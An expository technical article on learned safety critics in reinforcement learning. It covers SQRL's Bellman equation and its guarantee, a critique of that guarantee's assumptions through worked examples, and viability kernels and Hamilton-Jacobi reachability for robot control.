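# Assumptions behind learned safety critics: always-available recovery actions and problem-specific parameters

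## What a safety critic is and how it is used

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. The errors can cause damage, since a robot that learns to walk by falling over may break before it has learned. A safety critic is a common tool for limiting that damage. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes the machine's current situation and a possible action and estimates how likely failure is to follow. The control software can use the estimate to reject the action, switch to a more careful controller, or discourage risky behaviour during training.

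### A robot that must not fall

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a four-legged robot that, while learning to run, may crash and be too damaged to try again.

At each time step the robot is in some state (joint angles, body tilt, speed) and takes an action (a set of motor commands). A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action. Policies in this field usually include some randomness, so π assigns probabilities to actions. Physics and chance then determine the next state, and the robot receives a reward, for example for keeping close to a target speed. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so near rewards count more than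 distant ones. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

This description does not include falling. The obvious fix, a large negative reward for a fall, does not show the designer how probable an accident is under the resulting policy or let the designer limit that probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) explain this problem in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in a journal in 2005. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode. The return represents the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to include the loss of human lives in the same figure.

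A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two separate by adding a second signal, I(s), which equals 1 if s is a failure state (the robot is on the floor) and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose probability of failure stays under a limit. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is easy to recognise that a robot has fallen, and much harder to write down in advance all the conditions that lead to a fall. However, learning from this signal requires examples of failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that an agent that starts without data and has only a yes-or-no failure signal must fail a few times.

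### The equation

The failure signal is not useful by itself because it changes to 1 only after the robot has fallen. The safety critic learns from this signal to predict failure earlier, while the robot can still act differently.

Suppose the robot is in state s, takes action a, and follows policy π from then on. Let T be the number of steps until it first reaches a failure state. The quantity that the critic has to learn is

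Q(s, a) = E[γ^T]

where E stands for the expected value and γ^T counts as 0 if the robot never fails. This γ is the safety discount, a separate number from the discount on rewards. With γ = 1 the formula gives the plain probability of ever failing; with a smaller γ, a fall ten steps away weighs less than a fall at the next step.

Most papers write the same quantity as a discounted sum of the failure signal over all future steps. The two versions agree because the episode ends at failure, so the sum contains at most a single 1. If episodes continued after failure, a robot lying on the floor for fifty steps would add fifty 1s to the sum, which would no longer be a probability.

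Now split off one step. If s is itself a failure state, then T = 0 and Q(s, a) = 1. If it is not, one step passes, the robot arrives in a new state s′ and picks a new action a′ from π, and the wait that remains is one step shorter. That pulls a single factor γ out of the expectation, leaving γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]. The signal I(s) joins the two cases in one line:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

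This is the Bellman equation of the safety critic. Srinivasan and colleagues use it in their method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses it too. Because the equation links each state only to the next one, a network can learn from single recorded steps. For each step, the training program computes the right-hand side, taking the value of the next step from a slowly updated copy of the network, and moves the network's output for (s, a) closer to the result.

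### A corridor of five cells

In a small example, a robot moves along a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is a drop, and reaching it is a failure. Cell 4 is a docking station, where the episode ends safely. On cells 1, 2 and 3, the robot can step left or right, and its current policy chooses each with equal probability. γ is 0.7, the default in SQRL.

Write V(s) for the average of Q over the coin flip. Then V(0) = 1 and V(4) = 0, and since half of 0.7 is 0.35, the Bellman equation gives

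V(1) = 0.35 × (1 + V(2))

V(2) = 0.35 × (V(1) + V(3))

V(3) = 0.35 × V(2)

Substituting the outer two lines into the middle one gives V(2) = 0.1225 × (1 + 2 × V(2)), so V(2) is 0.1225 / 0.755, or about 0.162. Then V(1) ≈ 0.407 and V(3) ≈ 0.057. The critic's value for an action is 0.7 times the V of the cell the action leads to. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with γ = 1, which gives plain probabilities.

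| Cell | Action | Q with γ = 0.7 | Q with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, into the drop | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| 1 | right | 0.114 | 0.50 |
| 2 | left | 0.285 | 0.75 |
| 2 | right | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 3 | left | 0.114 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right, into the dock | 0 | 0 |

A learning program approximates the values step by step instead of solving the algebra. It starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere except at the drop, and applies the equation repeatedly. After the first pass, V(1) is 0.35 and the other two values are still zero. V(2) becomes 0.1225 on the second pass, and V(3) becomes 0.043 on the third, so nonzero values spread one cell further from the drop with each pass. If the data contain no falls, a critic that starts at zero stays at zero.

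Suppose a filter uses the values in the table and rejects every action above 0.1, SQRL's default threshold. On cell 1 it correctly rejects the step into the drop, but it also rejects the step right, which has a value of 0.114. Yet a robot that keeps stepping right reaches the dock in three steps with no risk. The value of 0.114 is still correct, because a critic always rates an action together with the policy that follows it, and here that policy is to flip coins after the step right.

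Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this problem in real learning tasks. Data from early, clumsy policies make even a cautious action look dangerous, because reckless actions follow it. They therefore train the critic to evaluate the policy that remains after the critic has removed the risky actions. In the corridor, V(1), V(2) and V(3) fall to zero under a policy that never steps left, so the critic allows the step right. This approach is somewhat circular, and in practice they compromised by collecting the critic's data with the filtered policy but computing the training targets with the unfiltered one. They did this because the critic is so pessimistic at the start that it would otherwise reject most of the safe actions too.

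### Three ways to use the number

The most direct way to use a safety critic is to reject risky actions and draw others. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as a mask over the policy. Actions whose critic value is above the risk threshold ε get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Continuous motor commands can't all be listed, so the program draws a batch of candidates and applies the mask to those. Bharadhwaj and colleagues draw up to 100 candidates and execute the one with the lowest predicted risk. They also train their critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that it errs on the side of caution. If no candidate passes, both methods choose the least risky one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode.

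Some recent filters adjust the agent's choices instead of only accepting or rejecting them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) computes the smallest change to a simulated quadruped's proposed action that improves the action's predicted safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies a critic to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and scales the probability of choosing each one by its estimated chance of finishing safely.

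A safety critic can also determine when to hand over control from one policy to another. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a task policy, which pursues only reward, and a recovery policy, which learns to bring the critic's value down. When the task policy proposes an action whose critic value is above ε, the program discards it and executes an action from the recovery policy instead. The program records the outcome under the action that the task policy *proposed*, so the task policy learns as if risky actions led back to safe states. If it learned from the executed action, it would never connect its risky proposal with the interruption and would keep proposing it.

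Researchers disagree about whether a separate recovery policy is worth having. Srinivasan and colleagues see removing the need for one as an advantage of filtering early. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy serving both reward and safety ends up compromised on both. A recovery policy can also supply actions that redrawing from the task policy cannot. If the robot is tilting badly and the task policy has learned only to run, a hundred draws from it may not include the one movement that restores balance.

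Finally, the critic's output can be used as a penalty when training the task policy. SQRL adds the term λ × (ε − Q(s, a)) to the objective, where λ is the penalty weight. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an action with a predicted risk of 0.3 lowers the objective by 0.4 units of reward. Training raises λ while predicted risk exceeds ε and lowers it when predicted risk is below ε. The penalty gradually makes the policy less likely to propose actions that a filter would have to remove. Because the penalty cannot block a proposed action, SQRL also uses a filter.

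### SQRL's two phases

A safety critic must be trained on examples of failure before it can predict them. SQRL collects these examples where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, on a robot moving slowly, or with a person standing by.

In the pre-training phase, the robot learns an easier version of the task in such a place. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards the policy for varying its choices as well as for doing the task, so the robot tries many things, and some of them end in a fall. The program alternates between improving the task policy on all the data so far and running a few new episodes under the current mask to update the critic. During these episodes it favours actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from them about the line between safe and unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues also choose ε and γ in this phase,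 because trying out values on the real task would be unsafe.

In the fine-tuning phase, the robot starts the real task with the pre-trained policy. The mask now applies to every action the robot takes, and the penalty term shapes the policy as it adapts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the discounted probability of failure stays below ε throughout this phase.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulation on three problems. In the first, a small quadruped called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and roughly three times as often when trained using soft actor-critic without a safety critic. In the second, a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, SQRL's failure rate was 1%. In the third, which involved turning a cube in a robotic hand,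 SQRL dropped the cube least often of the methods tested, but plain soft actor-critic became better at the task. Srinivasan and colleagues attributed this to an overcautious safety policy. All three target tasks closely resembled those used in pre-training, so the experiments did not test how a critic performs in a setting very different from the one in which it learned.

### Where the design came from

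Most early work on risk in reinforcement learning dealt with returns that vary a lot or have a very bad worst case. Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, and showed that a program can learn it as a second value function alongside the usual one. Their algorithm picks actions by a weighted sum, ξ × value − risk. It starts with ξ = 0, which produces the least risky policy and so shows whether the user's risk limit is attainable. It then raises ξ until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. On a six-by-six grid where moves went astray with probability 0.21 and the limit was 0.13, it stopped at ξ = 0.64. They also applied it to a tank that feeds a distillation column. Their basic definition of risk has no discount, but they offered a discounted version, partly because learning may oscillate when reward and risk have different discount factors. The discounted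 version also gives less weight to distant failures.

The other half of the design comes from industrial control. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted a learning program to explore the operation of a gas turbine without ever damaging it. They paired a safety function, which rates an action before the program executes it, with a backup policy that leads the plant from a critical state back to a safe one. The safety function estimates the worst reward to come if the backup policy takes over straight after the action, so it rates the action by whether the plant can still be rescued afterwards. In two experiments on a simplified turbine simulation, the program explored much of the reachable range without taking a damaging step. Hans and colleagues state that the method needs a safe policy to exist and exploration to begin in a safe state.

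SQRL, Recovery RL, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative safety critics all appeared in October 2020. All three extended the idea to deep neural networks and continuous motor commands, and Recovery RL also extended it to camera images and a physical robot.

Recent work still uses this design. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a robot arm to plug in a USB connector, using the Bellman equation above and a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations. Its critic also outputs a second number, which is higher when less data supports the critic's estimate, and the recovery policy takes over if either number is too high. Three-hour training sessions on the real arm averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 35 for an SQRL-style critic with the same recovery policy and 56 with no filter. Most of the improvement over the SQRL-style critic seems to come from the second number, because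 *SEVI* averaged 32 unsafe events without it. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also pairs a critic with a recovery policy, but its critic uses a learned model to simulate the next few steps. It reports 73.1% fewer failures that needed a person to step in, averaged over its real-robot tasks.

All of these systems assume that a better action is available. Redrawing helps only if an acceptable action exists, and a recovery policy helps only if the robot can still recover. The systems also depend on parameters that the equation doesn't determine. Srinivasan and colleagues call the threshold ε and the discount γ specific to the task and environment, and they lowered γ to 0.65 for the navigation problem. Shithil and Liu calibrated risk thresholds of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 for their three tasks. This leaves open whether there is always a safe action, and who sets the parameters and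 on what grounds. These questions are connected because a warning helps only while recovery is still possible, and the threshold and discount determine when the warning comes.

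## The safety guarantee and its premises

Srinivasan and colleagues support SQRL with a theorem, and one of its assumptions is that a safe action exists. The theorem covers every policy that arises while the robot fine-tunes on the real task. Once the mask has removed the risky actions from such a policy, the policy satisfies

E[Σ γ^t · I(s_t)] < ε

where the sum covers all steps t of an episode. The left side is the discounted probability of failure from the start of the episode.

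Srinivasan and colleagues derive this guarantee from four assumptions that they make for the analysis but not in their experiments. The low failure rates in those experiments are therefore separate evidence that neither confirms the theorem nor follows from it.

### The four assumptions

1. The critic is exact. For every state and action that the robot has experienced, the critic's output equals the true discounted probability of future failure.
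2. The risk of immediate failure is never small. For every state s, action a and failure state s′, the probability P(s′ | s, a) is either 0 or greater than ε.
3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that the robot meets during fine-tuning.
4. A safe action always exists, in the following sense: from every non-failed state s, some action a has a non-zero probability of leading to another non-failed state.

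The appendix adds two conditions on the pre-trained policy. It must give every action nonzero probability, and it must already be ε-safe in the pre-training environment, meaning its discounted probability of failure there is below ε.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a formula for the masked policy, written π̄:

π̄(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if Q(s, a) < ε, and 0 otherwise

Z(s) is the total probability that the original policy π gives to the actions that pass. Suppose π chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first has a critic value above ε. The mask removes the first action, so Z(s) is 0.5, and dividing by it raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. If no action passes, Z(s) is 0 and the formula divides by zero, so π̄ is defined only in states where at least one action passes.

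Srinivasan and colleagues then argue by contradiction, supposing that the masked policy has a discounted failure probability of ε or more. To fail, the robot must at some point take an action that can lead directly to a failure state. By assumption 2, that action leads there with a probability above ε, so its true value is also above ε. By assumptions 1 and 3, the critic outputs this true value even on the new task. The mask must then have given the action probability zero, which contradicts the robot having taken it. Assumption 4 ensures that the mask always leaves the robot another action.

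One step of the argument contains an arithmetic slip. An action that fails immediately with probability P has a critic value of at least γP, because the critic discounts a failure one step ahead by γ. With SQRL's default values of γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an action that fails with probability 0.12 can have a value of only 0.084, which is below ε, so it passes the mask. For the step to be valid, assumption 2 must require a probability of at least ε/γ, which is about 0.143 here. The mask then removes every action that could cause a failure at the next step, so the masked policy never fails as long as it always has an action left.

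### A robot on ice

Assumption 4 does not ensure that an action is left. Suppose a robot is on a sheet of ice. Whichever way it steps, it falls with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches another spot on the ice. Every action is equally risky, so the critic has the same value Q everywhere, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q = 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × Q)

which gives Q = 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32.

All four assumptions can hold here. The critic has only one number to learn, so it can be exact. Each step leads to a fall with probability 0.2, which is above both 0.1 and the corrected limit of 0.143. The robot can visit every part of the ice during pre-training. From every spot, each action has a 0.8 probability of leading to another non-failed state. Yet every policy on the ice has a discounted failure probability of 0.32, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the mask removes every action and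 the masked policy is undefined. The robot has about an 11% chance of still standing after ten steps, and it is certain to fall eventually.

The appendix's version of the theorem excludes this example, because no policy on the ice is ε-safe. But the problem returns if the robot starts on a dry floor, where its action carries it onto the ice with probability 0.05 and otherwise into a dry room, where it is safe as long as it keeps still. If the pre-trained policy keeps still in that room, the action has a value of 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.32, or about 0.011, which is far below the threshold, so the policy is ε-safe. The robot still ends up on the ice one time in twenty, and the masked policy is undefined there.

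Assumption 4 would be enough in a deterministic environment, where any outcome with non-zero probability is certain and the robot could therefore keep moving from one non-failed state to another forever. Every non-failed state would then be viable. This is a demanding condition because it rules out states such as a car that is still intact but moving too fast to stop before a wall. In a stochastic environment, the assumption is much weaker, since the non-zero probability may be 0.8 or one in a million, and the risks of successive steps add up. The weaker version applies to SQRL's navigation task, which includes random noise in the robot's movements.

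### A premise that is strong enough

The proof instead requires that in every state the robot reaches, at least one action has both a non-zero probability under the policy and a critic value below ε. Srinivasan and colleagues rely on this condition without listing it as an assumption. They take it for granted in the starting state in a lemma in the main text, and they note in the appendix that masking works as long as such actions exist.

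The stronger premise makes most of the proof unnecessary. If the critic is exact for the masked policy, the risk in any state is the average of Q over the actions the mask keeps. Each of those values is below ε, so their average is too. The difficult part was showing that the mask always keeps an action, which is now part of the premise.

The stronger premise is also harder to check. An engineer can judge assumption 4 by looking at the robot and its surroundings. The stronger premise also depends on the current policy, the critic, the threshold and the discount, and it has to hold for every policy that arises during training. In the corridor example, the premise fails because the critic causes the mask to remove both actions on cell 1, even though a sensible policy would be safe there. The premise can also fail if training leads the policy to give almost no probability to the safe action.

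The premise is also stricter than the bound requires. The robot on the dry floor has a discounted failure probability of only 0.011, yet it violates the premise because it sometimes reaches the ice. If the designer adds a rule for what the robot does when no action passes, and the critic is exact for the policy including that rule, the averaging argument requires a passing action only in the starting state. The bound then holds for the episode as a whole, but it does not limit the failure probability of a robot that is already on the ice.

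### Testing the other assumptions

Assumption 1 requires an exact critic, but a critic can be exact only for a particular policy. The theorem concerns the masked policy, and the mask depends on the critic. This definition is circular, and sometimes no masked policy is consistent with its own critic. Suppose a robot can stop, which ends the episode safely, or hop, which earns reward, causes a fall with probability 0.12 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Before masking, its policy chooses each action half the time. If the mask removes hopping, the robot would stop after a single hop, so hopping has a value of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, and the mask should have allowed it. If the mask allows hopping, the robot hops again half the time, so the value rises to about 0.121, and the mask should have removed it.

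In practice, SQRL avoids the circularity by computing the critic's training targets with the unfiltered policy, so the critic learns the risk of π rather than π̄. This departs from the theorem but need not weaken the bound. If the critic is exact for π, the mask removes the riskier actions, so the masked policy is never riskier than π, and the true risk of an allowed action is at most the critic's value. In the hopping example, the critic's value is 0.121 and the mask removes the hop. The disadvantage is that the critic can be too pessimistic, as in the corridor.

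A more serious problem arises when the policy changes but the critic does not. The published fine-tuning procedure has no step that updates the pre-trained critic, although a corollary in the appendix assumes an up-to-date critic for each new policy. Suppose the pre-trained policy almost always stops after a hop. The critic's value for hopping is about 0.084, which is correct for that policy, and the mask allows it. If the new task rewards hopping, the robot may learn to hop at every step. Its discounted failure probability is then 0.084 / 0.384, or about 0.22, which is more than twice the threshold even though the mask always left at least one action available.

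The corrected form of assumption 2 would prevent this. An action that fails immediately with a probability of at least 0.143 has a value of at least 0.1, whatever the robot does afterwards, so even an outdated critic would block it. However, few physical systems satisfy either form of the assumption. As a robot with noisy steering approaches a lava pit, its chance of sliding in usually rises gradually from zero, passing through the small values that the assumption rules out.

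Assumption 3 concerns states and actions, but the physics can change too. Srinivasan and colleagues define the critic's target using the transition probabilities of the pre-training environment, but allow the real task to have different ones. In one of their experiments, the friction under the quadruped's feet was 25% higher during fine-tuning. Such a change could make a previously exact critic wrong, even if the robot met only familiar states and actions. The other quadruped task, in which the robot had to walk faster, is likely to produce unfamiliar states. Srinivasan and colleagues name the critic's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a topic for future work.

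Some later designs try to reduce the harm from an inexact critic. Ju and colleagues train several critics on the same data and combine their predictions, giving the most pessimistic ones the most weight. How much the critics disagree also gives a rough measure of uncertainty. This method makes overconfidence less likely in unfamiliar states, but it cannot guarantee that the combined estimate is correct.

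### How other papers state the premise

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns a set of skills from recorded robot behaviour with labels for safe and unsafe actions. A new policy then chooses among those skills. The paper assumes that every state s has an action a with ω(s, a) = 0, where ω(s, a) is 1 if the action causes a safety violation and 0 if it does not. This assumption is worded like SQRL's assumption 4 but is much stronger. The safe action causes no violation at all and leads to a state that also has a safe action, so the robot can avoid violations forever. The ice does not satisfy this assumption, because no step there is certain to be safe.

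SAFER's guarantee needs a second assumption, that the learned model assigns every safe action a far higher likelihood than any unsafe one. The policy picks a point z, which the model converts into a motor command, and points near zero generally produce more typical commands. Slack and colleagues argue that there must be a limit η such that every z between −η and η produces a safe action. Their proof is only a sketch, and in practice they estimate η from data and accept some unsafe actions, up to 15% in the main experiments, where a simulated arm had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. Over 50,000 training steps, the average number of violations ranged from 7 to 1,707 across six tasks. SAFER had fewer violations on every task than the earlier skill-learning method they compared it with, but well above the zero in the theory.

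Papers from 2025 and 2026 still state premises of this kind, often more explicitly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that from every safe state there is a sequence of actions that keeps every possible later state safe. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) study how to retrain a policy for a new task without losing its safety on the old one. They assume that wherever some action is unsafe, another action has no chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and they explain that this excludes states in which failure is unavoidable. They tested the method on small grid worlds, where a program can list all the states and check the assumption.

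Other designs handle the problem inside the filter. The proof in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) separates states in which the filter allows at least one action from those in which it allows none, and assumes nothing about what the agent does in the latter. Ju and colleagues add a slack variable to their safety constraint, which allows the constraint to be relaxed. Such a filter can always return an action, but the action may not meet the original safety requirement.

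Ascari and colleagues build the premise into their driving simulation, whose rules label the action "stop" as safe in every state. This label is too optimistic on one of their two maps, where the vehicle has a 0.3 probability at each step of repeating its previous action instead of the chosen one. A command to stop close to pedestrians may therefore have no effect. Their critic, which rates whole manoeuvres, seems to compensate for much of this. With pre-training, it led to 98% fewer violations on that map than a filter that rated single actions.

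Some methods assume a safe policy instead of a safe action in every state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a set of prior policies that meet the safety limit with a margin. As long as the method's statistical estimates hold, these policies stay in the permitted set throughout learning, so that set is never empty. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that at least one policy meets the limit from the starting state. When its filter blocks an action, it substitutes one that keeps the risk as low as the current state allows. Such an action exists in every state, including on the ice, because the filter requires only the lowest available risk, not a risk below a fixed threshold.

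Heck and colleagues prove that, under this weaker assumption, no filter can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and leave alone every policy that meets it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. A filter has information only about the agent's current room. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it permits the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with the policy that takes it only there, which meets the limit. Heck and colleagues also point out that the usual probabilistic filters do not guarantee an overall limit, because they evaluate each action separately and an agent can take several acceptable risks in a row.

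A filter can guarantee the overall limit by tracking how much risk remains. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent an initial budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets may not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least an upper bound on the risk of the safest policy from that state. In the dry-floor example, suppose the limit on the undiscounted probability of falling is 0.1. The ice needs a budget of 1 because a fall there is eventually certain. The robot reaches the ice with probability 0.05, so this uses 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 of the current budget. The remaining 0.05 allows a budget of about 0.053 in the dry room, which the robot reaches with probability 0.95.

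The budget for the ice is large enough to permit the actions available there, so the robot is never left without a permitted action, and the limit still holds from the start. To calculate these budgets, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need a finite description of the safety-relevant states and enough sampled data to bound the probability of moving between them. SQRL's critic needs neither, which makes it easier to apply to a walking robot, but it has no comparable way to ensure that the robot always has a permitted action.

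## Not having failed and being able to stay safe

SQRL assumes only that every non-failed state has an action that may lead to another non-failed state. But some non-failed states lead to failure whatever the robot does. A driver who has braked too late is in such a state for a second or so before the crash.

### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), cannot steer, and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². A car braking from speed v at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds and v²/(2b) metres, so this car needs at least 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop.

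At 30 metres from the wall, the car can still stop with 5 metres to spare. If the driver waits until 20 metres to brake fully, the car hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later, at about 9 m/s. The failure signal stays at 0 until the impact.

Neither state is a failure. The first is viable, meaning that some policy can avoid failure forever from there, and the second is doomed, meaning that no policy can. Viability depends on speed as well as distance, because the stopping distance is 6.25 metres at 10 m/s and more than 56 metres at 30 m/s. A car can also become doomed without any visible event. If the driver at 30 metres keeps a constant speed, the car passes the 25-metre mark after a quarter of a second, and a warning after that cannot prevent the crash.

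Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues note in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some papers call any non-failed state safe, while others call only viable states safe. They choose the first meaning, so a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery counts as safe until it hits the ground. Yu, Ma and colleagues do the same in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), reserve "safe" for viable states and use "dead ends" for states from which failure is unavoidable. A promise to keep an agent in safe states is therefore much stronger under the second meaning.

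### Viability kernel, control-invariant sets and feasible sets

The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define it as the set of states from which some policy avoids the failure states at all times with probability 1. For the car, it contains every combination of distance and speed v where the distance is greater than v²/16.

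A set of states is control-invariant if every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside the set. A system can have many such sets. For example, the states in which the car is parked form one, and the states from which it could stop by braking at only 4 m/s² form another. At 20 m/s, stopping that gently requires more than 50 metres. If a control-invariant set contains no failure states, all its states are viable, because the agent can always choose an action that keeps it inside. The viability kernel is also control-invariant, since a safe path from a viable state passes only through viable states. It is therefore the largest control-invariant set without failures.

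A feasible set is usually defined for one policy and contains the states from which that policy never fails. If a cautious driver never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the state at 30 metres lies outside the feasible set of that driver's policy, although it is viable. Yu and colleagues also define the largest feasible set, which contains every state from which at least one policy stays within the constraints. In the deterministic systems they study, this set is the same as the viability kernel.

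For a small deterministic system, a program can compute the kernel by elimination. It starts with all non-failed states and repeatedly deletes any state from which every action leads to a failure or to a deleted state, until no more can be deleted. Larger systems can have too many states for this. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of traditional grid-based methods at about six state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, the car needs 10,000 cells, and a simulated walking robot with 17 variables would need 10³⁴.

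On the ice sheet from the previous section, random disturbances will eventually make the robot fall, so no spot is viable in the strict sense. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure for T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Which states count as viable then depends on the choice of T and δ. For example, the robot on the ice stays upright for T steps with probability 0.8^T. If δ is 0.5, the ice is viable for T = 3, where the probability is 0.51, but not for T = 4, where it is 0.41.

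### The premise as a claim about doomed states

In a deterministic system, SQRL's premise is equivalent to the claim that there are no doomed states. If the premise is true, the agent can always move from one non-failed state to another, so every non-failed state is viable. Conversely, if every non-failed state is viable, each has a safe path whose first action leads to another non-failed state, so the premise is true.

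This is easy to miss when checking the premise one state at a time. Suppose the car's computer sets the brakes ten times a second. At 20 metres, every setting leaves the car short of the wall a tenth of a second later, so the condition holds. It also holds in most of the states that follow, and fails only just before the impact, when the car will hit the wall whatever the setting. An engineer who tested a random sample of states might never find one of these exceptions, but the car will crash from every state that inevitably leads to one.

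Familiar domains differ in whether they contain doomed states:

| Domain | Doomed states? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld where the agent moves one cell at a time and can stop or turn back | No | None |
| Walking robot | Yes | The robot has tipped too far to catch itself but is not yet on the ground |
| Vehicle with momentum | Yes | The car is 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s |
| Object held in a hand | Yes | The object has slipped from the fingers and is still in the air |

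The premise normally fails in the kinds of problem that make up two of SQRL's three tests, the walking quadruped and the cube in a robotic hand. Speed also matters. At 1 m/s the car needs only about 6 centimetres to stop, so a slow vehicle behaves almost like an agent in a gridworld. But even a gridworld can have doomed states if it has one-way passages that lead to a trap.

The designer could make the premise true by labelling every doomed state as a failure. The car would then count as failed once its distance is v²/16 or less. But the designer would need to know this boundary in advance, and nobody has a formula that simple for a stumbling robot.

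### A value that marks the boundary

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, describes the boundary by a value that a program can learn. It replaces the yes-or-no failure signal with a margin h(s), which is negative while the system is within its limits and positive when it is beyond them. For the car, h can be minus the distance to the wall. The highest h along a path then measures its worst moment, and the reachability value is the lowest such maximum that any policy can achieve:

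V*(s) = min over π of [max over t of h(s_t)]

For the car, this is v²/16 − d, where d is the distance to the wall. At 30 metres the value is −5, because the car can stop 5 metres short of the wall. At 20 metres it is +5, because the car would need another 5 metres beyond the wall to stop. The value is negative for viable states and positive for doomed or failed ones.

The value obeys its own Bellman equation, because the worst moment of a path is either now or later:

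V*(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V*(s′)}

Suppose the car at 30 metres can either brake fully or coast for the next second. Braking brings it to 14 metres at 12 m/s, where the value is 9 − 14 = −5. Coasting brings it to 10 metres at 20 m/s, where the value is 25 − 10 = 15, which is positive, so the car can no longer avoid failure. The lower value, −5, is above the current h of −30, so the equation again gives −5.

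A learning program cannot rely on this equation alone, because it has false solutions. If h never exceeds 100, a value of 100 in every state satisfies the equation, and a program that started from this guess would treat every state as doomed forever. Ganai and colleagues describe a remedy that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019, which adds a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)}

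Applying this equation to any two guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. The equation therefore has only one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value.

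With a smaller γ, the boundary can end up in the wrong place. For the doomed car at 20 metres, with full braking and half-second steps, h goes through −20, −11, −4, 1 and 4 before settling at 5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about 4.5, which correctly marks the car as doomed. With γ = 0.7, it is about −7.7, so the car appears viable, because its present distance from the wall outweighs the later collision. The sign changes at a γ of about 0.9.

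Some recent work tries to avoid this distortion. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) propose a different equation that has a unique solution and keeps the boundary at zero. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains on yes-or-no labels for whether a state is in the viability kernel, because discounted values can shrink as the horizon grows.

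### How this differs from a failure probability

A safety critic like SQRL's estimates the discounted probability of failure under the current policy. The reachability value instead measures how far the system stays from its limits under the best available policy.

If the failure signal I(s) replaces h(s), the discounted reachability equation becomes the safety critic's Bellman equation, except that it uses the best next action instead of the policy's average. V(s) is then 1 in a failure state and γ · min over a of V(s′) everywhere else. In a deterministic system, V is zero in every viable state and positive in every doomed one.

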